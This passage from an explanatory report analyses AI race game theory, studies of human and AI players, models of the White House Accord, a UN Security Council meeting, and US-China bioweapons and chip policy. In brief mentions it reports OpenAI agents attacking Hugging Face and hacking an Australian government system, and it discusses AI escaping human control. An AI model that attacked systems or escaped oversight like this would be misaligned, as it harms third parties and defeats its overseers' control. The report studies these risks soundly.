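| Maximum risk | What holds | Which pays both players more? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | Racing | Safety |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Either | Safety |
| Above 0.921 | Safety | Safety |

### What the cut-offs mean for leaders who warn

When the risk is below 0.515, a rival can fully believe a warning and still do better by being unsafe. An AI leader in that position needs a rule or penalty that changes the payoffs. More evidence of danger will help only if it raises the estimated risk above that cut-off.

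When the risk is between 0.515 and 0.921, the leader also has to persuade rivals that others will be careful. At a risk of 0.7, a player does better by being safe if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the other will be safe too. At 0.6, the player needs to be about 68% sure. In this range, joint statements, visits by evaluators and a delay that rivals can verify may achieve more than further essays about the danger. Above 0.921, a convincing warning is enough, because a player does better by being safe whatever the rival does.

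These cut-offs come from the prizes in one small game, so they are not estimates of the risk at which AI companies would slow down. But they show how high a purely selfish player's threshold can be. Both players in this game earn more by racing even when the risk of a setback is 10%, which would be an appalling risk if the setback were human extinction.

Safety is also more fragile than the first table suggests, because a player can gain by being unsafe in just one round. At a maximum risk of 70%, someone who is unsafe only in the first of nine rounds finishes half a step ahead of a rival who is always safe, and wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only about 8%. That is worth about 102 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Fernández Domingos and Han found that unconditional safety was never stable once players could use such strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, a strategy of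 starting safe and then copying the other player could survive.

### How people played

The participants responded much less to risk than the payoffs would suggest. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At 90%, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if both were safe.

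Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the groups at 60% and 90%, a comparison they had planned in advance. They also found that a person's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices. Their other findings come from unplanned analyses, so they are more likely to be due to chance.

The clearest result is that people copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just made one. This fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

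The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. This result was statistically significant in just one of the two fullest analyses. The pattern disappeared or slightly reversed after a player's own unsafe choice.

The rules of the game also encouraged players who were behind to take risks, because only a winner could suffer a setback from unsafe development. That may be realistic for a struggling start-up, but it is a poor model of a catastrophe that harms winners and losers alike. The players were also anonymous and had no employees, shareholders or regulators to answer to.

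### How AI models played

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game in August, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

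Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did. It chose the unsafe option in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10%, and in almost none when it was 90%. But models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Describing the company's executive as keen on risk instead of very cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

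The researchers also tested whether a small open model, not one of the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may well do better, but the study does not show this. The study is therefore weak evidence about how AI models reason in a race, and even weaker evidence about the people who run AI companies.

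In games with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, although Armstrong and colleagues' model might lead one to expect that they would. The payments also changed with the number of players, so the games did not isolate the effect of adding players.

### The White House Accord in a model of three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to the White House Accord, which provides for audits and oversight but sets no speed limit. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

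Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan takes to mean misaligned AI. Few people would put the risk that high, so Gan repeats the main calculation with a 25% chance.

| | Three companies race | One rule sets the same pace for all |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
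| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |
| Chance of catastrophe in the lower-risk version | 25% | 4% |

The common rule would earn the three companies the most in total, so even their shareholders would gain from it. The companies race anyway because each wants to get ahead of the others and counts only its own share of the harm its speed might do to all three. A rule that could delay AI by at most 12 months would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

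Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. But audits could reduce the risk if they led companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond to the added safety by racing faster.

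If one of the three companies adopts the slow pace by itself, the others slow down a little too, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Gan stresses that this reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, but that is not far below a one-third share, so the result is more encouraging than Gan makes it sound. It counts against the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause, that careless developers would set the pace. By Gan's formula, however, the company that slows down would see its chance of winning the commercial prize fall from one in three to about 1%.

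These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan set the value of being early so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. No value produces that choice if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Each company also picks one level of effort and keeps to it, so the threat of a renewed race, which sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cannot work here.

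Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the common pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, since none could then get ahead. Publishing might reduce the danger from misaligned AI, but it could increase the danger from misuse, because attackers could use the findings too.

### When the disaster happens to someone else

The models of Fudenberg and Koh, Tan, and Gan all assume that a disaster ruins every company in the race. That assumption suits an AI system that escapes human control, but an attack with a biological weapon could kill a great many people and do fairly little harm to the company whose model helped the attacker.

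In the race game, if the chance of disaster is still 0.7 but the winner loses only a tenth of its earnings when disaster strikes, a player who switches to unsafe against a safe rival can expect 0.93 × 121.6, or about 113 points. Mutual safety is then no longer stable. Two unsafe players can expect about 63 points each, more than the 59 they would each earn if both were safe, so they have no reason to want an agreement, although the danger to everyone else is as great as before. For mutual safety to be stable at that level of risk, the winner would have to lose about three quarters of its earnings in a disaster.

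*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of invented dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one about misuse. Two companies are about to sell similar models and must decide whether to enforce strict safeguards. If only one is strict, its risky customers move to the other, and the global risk stays high. Each company does best by quietly loosening its safeguards while its rival remains strict, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The scenario is only an illustration, but unlike the race models, it recognizes that attackers can choose the less guarded model.

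Ordinary accidents can create a similar problem. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a company that sells access to its model to other businesses, which bear the cost of the model's mistakes. The AI company can recover part of the value of safety work through higher fees, but it may still invest less than is best for the industry as a whole. Minimum safety standards increase investment, but very strict ones might drive the company out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, where victims are often not customers, so fees could not reflect what safety is worth to them.

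AI companies take voluntary precautions anyway, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence about how well these work in the long run.

Companies might fear a biological attack more if they expected governments to respond by shutting down the whole industry. An attack would then threaten all their profits, much as disaster does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and self-interest could keep them restrained. But each company would have to expect such a severe response and think an attack likely enough to matter. The models mostly assume that everyone knows the risk and agrees on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that puts the yearly risk at 20% could slow down together with a rival that agrees, but it could not rely on a rival that puts the risk at 2% to slow down too.

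## The proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons and US-China rivalry

No authority can set one pace for AI companies in both the United States and China, as a government can for the companies in its own country. The UN Security Council comes closest because its resolutions can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September 2026, eleven days after calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked the Council to start with a much smaller step, such as an agreement not to use AI to make biological weapons.

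### The Security Council meeting

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The ambassadors heard from Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

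Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He called for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Two months later, Anthropic delayed its own training. This showed that one company could slow down, but such a delay does not make rivals do the same.

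Altman said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep those systems safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings about new threats. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him saying that competing countries have sometimes cooperated "in the face of a powerful new technology".

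Amodei, speaking by video, made three requests:

- narrow agreements "that all countries can support", such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments;
- global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

Delangue disliked the frightening language. He thought the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI, which would suit Hugging Face, since it hosts open models.

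The best-documented evidence before the Council was about loss of control over AI. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, and Bengio said independent experts had confirmed what such agents did. This evidence does not show that AI can help a terrorist make a pathogen, which is the danger the proposed ban addresses.

*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei also spoke about Anthropic's announcement that day that Claude had discovered an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a finding he called preliminary. The discovery may be good for medicine, and the announcement was certainly good publicity for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

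### How governments answered

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global structure to constrain it. Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) contrasts this with the response of British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband, who said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards.

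China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and asked governments to encourage open-source AI. He also called for a firm crackdown on misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminals. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls, and that international talks should proceed by consensus between governments.

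The United States, which has the strongest AI companies, opposed new global rules, and China, its main challenger, supported them. Both positions largely fit the countries' interests. China also gives up little by supporting UN rules while the United States refuses them. But Fu's remark about terrorists is the best sign from the meeting that China might accept Amodei's narrow proposal.

### Why a hostile state might agree

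Amodei argued in January that there is reason for optimism because dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either. An epidemic that began in an enemy's country could reach their own people within weeks. Unlike a limit on the speed of AI development, an agreement against bioterrorism also does not require a state to give up its place in the AI race.

This argument works for stopping terrorists, but it is less convincing as a reason to trust governments, because a state can fear other people's biological weapons and still want its own. The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was only after scientists defected.

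### What a ban would add to the 1972 treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its members, including the United States, China and Russia, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production", so the ban already covers weapons designed with AI. Members also promise not to help others make such weapons, and to prevent people on their territory from making them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to have laws against terrorists making or acquiring biological weapons.

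A simple promise not to use AI for biological weapons would therefore add almost nothing to existing law. It might have some political value, because governments that have agreed on one thing may find it easier to agree on the next. But it would not stop terrorists who ignore the existing ban.

An agreement could do more if it stated what each country must require of its AI developers, which neither the convention nor the resolution does. For example, governments could promise to make developers test models for dangerous biological abilities, maintain safeguards on models that have them, and report serious attempts at misuse. Such an agreement would work against terrorists even though they aren't parties to it, because it would bind the companies whose models they need.

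It would also be much harder to negotiate. The maker of an open-weight model cannot maintain safeguards after release, so China would have to restrict open-weight models, which Fu asked everyone to encourage. If the agreement exempted them, attackers would use them. Leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data, as David Manheim suggested, might be a compromise.

### What verification would require

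The convention has no system of inspections. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes its provisions for monitoring and verification as weak and its staff and resources as "meager". Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and trade secrets at risk. Verification is difficult mainly because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon.

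AI adds a similar difficulty because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask a model the same question. How hard it is to check compliance with a rule depends on what the rule forbids.

| Rule | What inspectors would need | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI to make biological weapons | Access to laboratories and to records of what people ask models | Run a private copy of a model for a secret laboratory |
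| Developers safeguard models with dangerous biological abilities | The models, and testers who can recognise a dangerous answer | Safeguard the public version and keep another without safeguards |
| Nobody trains a model with more than a set amount of computing | Counts of chips and records from large data centres | Spread the training over many small sites |

The ban on use is the easiest of these rules to agree on but the hardest to verify. A limit on training is the hardest to agree on, but it is the easiest to verify because large data centres use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide.

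A rule requiring safeguards would be moderately hard to verify. Inspectors could try to get dangerous answers from a model, but they would also have to confirm that it was the same model the public used, perhaps by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. The host country could also learn something about weapons from their questions. But a state gains little military advantage by leaving a public chatbot unguarded, so it has less reason to cheat on this rule than on a limit on its own AI, and imperfect checks might be enough.

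Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best AI companies. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that democracies acting without other countries would struggle to verify compliance and to make their rules seem legitimate. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures now. This makes sense even if no agreement is expected soon, because the tools will take time to build and governments may need them at short notice.

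### How much the American lead allows

As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What*, a central idea in Amodei's September essay is that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would pose "grave danger" to the world. He expects those projects to take risks that American companies avoid. Even if they escaped disaster, he writes, they could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

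If American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at their current pace, the two will be level after a year, because the Americans will have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve. The slowdown will have delayed American AI by six months, the length of the original lead. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last two years, but the delay would still be six months.

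Late in 2026 the American lead seemed to be about that long or shorter. Raschka and Epoch AI found that open models lagged by about three months in general and six to seven months in cyber abilities. Because the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, those lags are also a rough guide to the American lead. The real lead may be longer, because American companies reportedly have much stronger models they have not released, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

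The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate covers only two sites, but it suggests that Chinese companies would struggle to keep pace if progress depended mainly on computing power.

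On these figures, Amodei's rule allows a delay of perhaps three to seven months. Anthropic's six-week delay is well within that limit, but the "extra year or two" he hoped to gain exceeds it. He also told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make the AI it releases safe. He can keep both that promise and the American lead only if making the AI safe takes no longer than the lead allows, or if Anthropic holds back its products while continuing to develop them.

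Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a similar objection. He thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. But a major arms treaty can easily take longer than six months to negotiate, so the pause might use up the lead before the two countries reached an agreement.

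Bauschard questions whether a lead in AI matters as much as Amodei thinks. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and engineers to make drones, and one country might lead in mathematics while another leads in robotics. This is a good reason to ask which abilities a rival would gain, and how soon, before treating every month of lead as vital.

He also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey its government. That is unfair, because Amodei says China's projects might lose control of their AI, and he discusses military domination as something that could follow if they keep control.

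### Chip controls

Amodei wants American companies to use their lead over China to slow down, and he also wants to lengthen that lead. In the September essay he urged the US government to refuse China both advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He also wanted tougher action against chip smugglers and against Chinese companies that rent computing power remotely from data centres in other countries. With fewer chips, Chinese companies would advance more slowly, so American ones could slow down for longer without falling behind.

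The US government restricted remote access two months later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. These data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

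China may find ways around the controls. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, but the more China relies on its own chips, the less the United States can slow it by withholding American chips.

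Controls would also do little to prevent misuse. They might delay the next powerful Chinese open model, but attackers could instead use the best American open one, which Raschka put only about six months behind the leading closed models.

### Chinese reactions

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reports that Beijing also described the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

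The state-run Global Times gathered three researchers to criticise the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but wants to use chip restrictions to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

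These researchers were speaking in a state newspaper, so their comments are weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in private. But Xiang's point is strong, because few governments would sign an agreement designed to keep them in second place. Xiao is also right that Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

Some Americans agree. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard worries that a large American lead could provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if its leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

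However, the chip controls have not prevented every agreement. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, China agreed to a channel for warnings about AI incidents, even though the United States had kept chip controls out of the proposal. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits it could verify. The controls are probably a much bigger obstacle to a shared limit on the pace of AI development than to a ban on helping bioterrorists, because only the limit on pace affects who is ahead.

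### Is China racing for the same goal?

Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese officials talk about AI differently. President Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington that month that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 mainly aims to get factories, hospitals and public services to use AI, and its headline targets are for how widely people use it, not how powerful it becomes.

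Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said its goal is artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The government may also want more than it says in public. The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI, but not that its leaders have committed to reaching superintelligence first.

If they haven't, they would give up less under a limit on recursive self-improvement than Amodei fears, and they might accept one. The difference matters much less for misuse, because a Chinese company that publishes a model with expert knowledge of viruses and without safeguards creates the same danger whether it was trying to build superintelligence or a better assistant for hospitals.

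### The incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that by the end of Xi's visit five days later, both governments had agreed to set it up and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The United States had rejected global rules at the Security Council only days earlier, so it seems to object more to new international bodies than to agreements with one rival.

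On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the new chip rule took effect, Fu Cong again warned the Security Council against "erecting technological barriers" (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)).

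Such a hotline could be most useful if AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, or the reverse. The victims might think the other state had attacked them deliberately, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Such warnings do not always come quickly. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) links to a report that Australia learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government system.

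The channel could also help against biological weapons, but only if the two governments decide that attempted misuse counts as an incident. One government could then warn the other that someone in the other's territory was using a model to plan an attack, in time to make an arrest. The channel would not slow AI development in either country or prove that either side was keeping its promises. But it requires no inspectors and gives neither country an advantage in the race, so it is about the easiest form of cooperation on bioterrorism for them to try.
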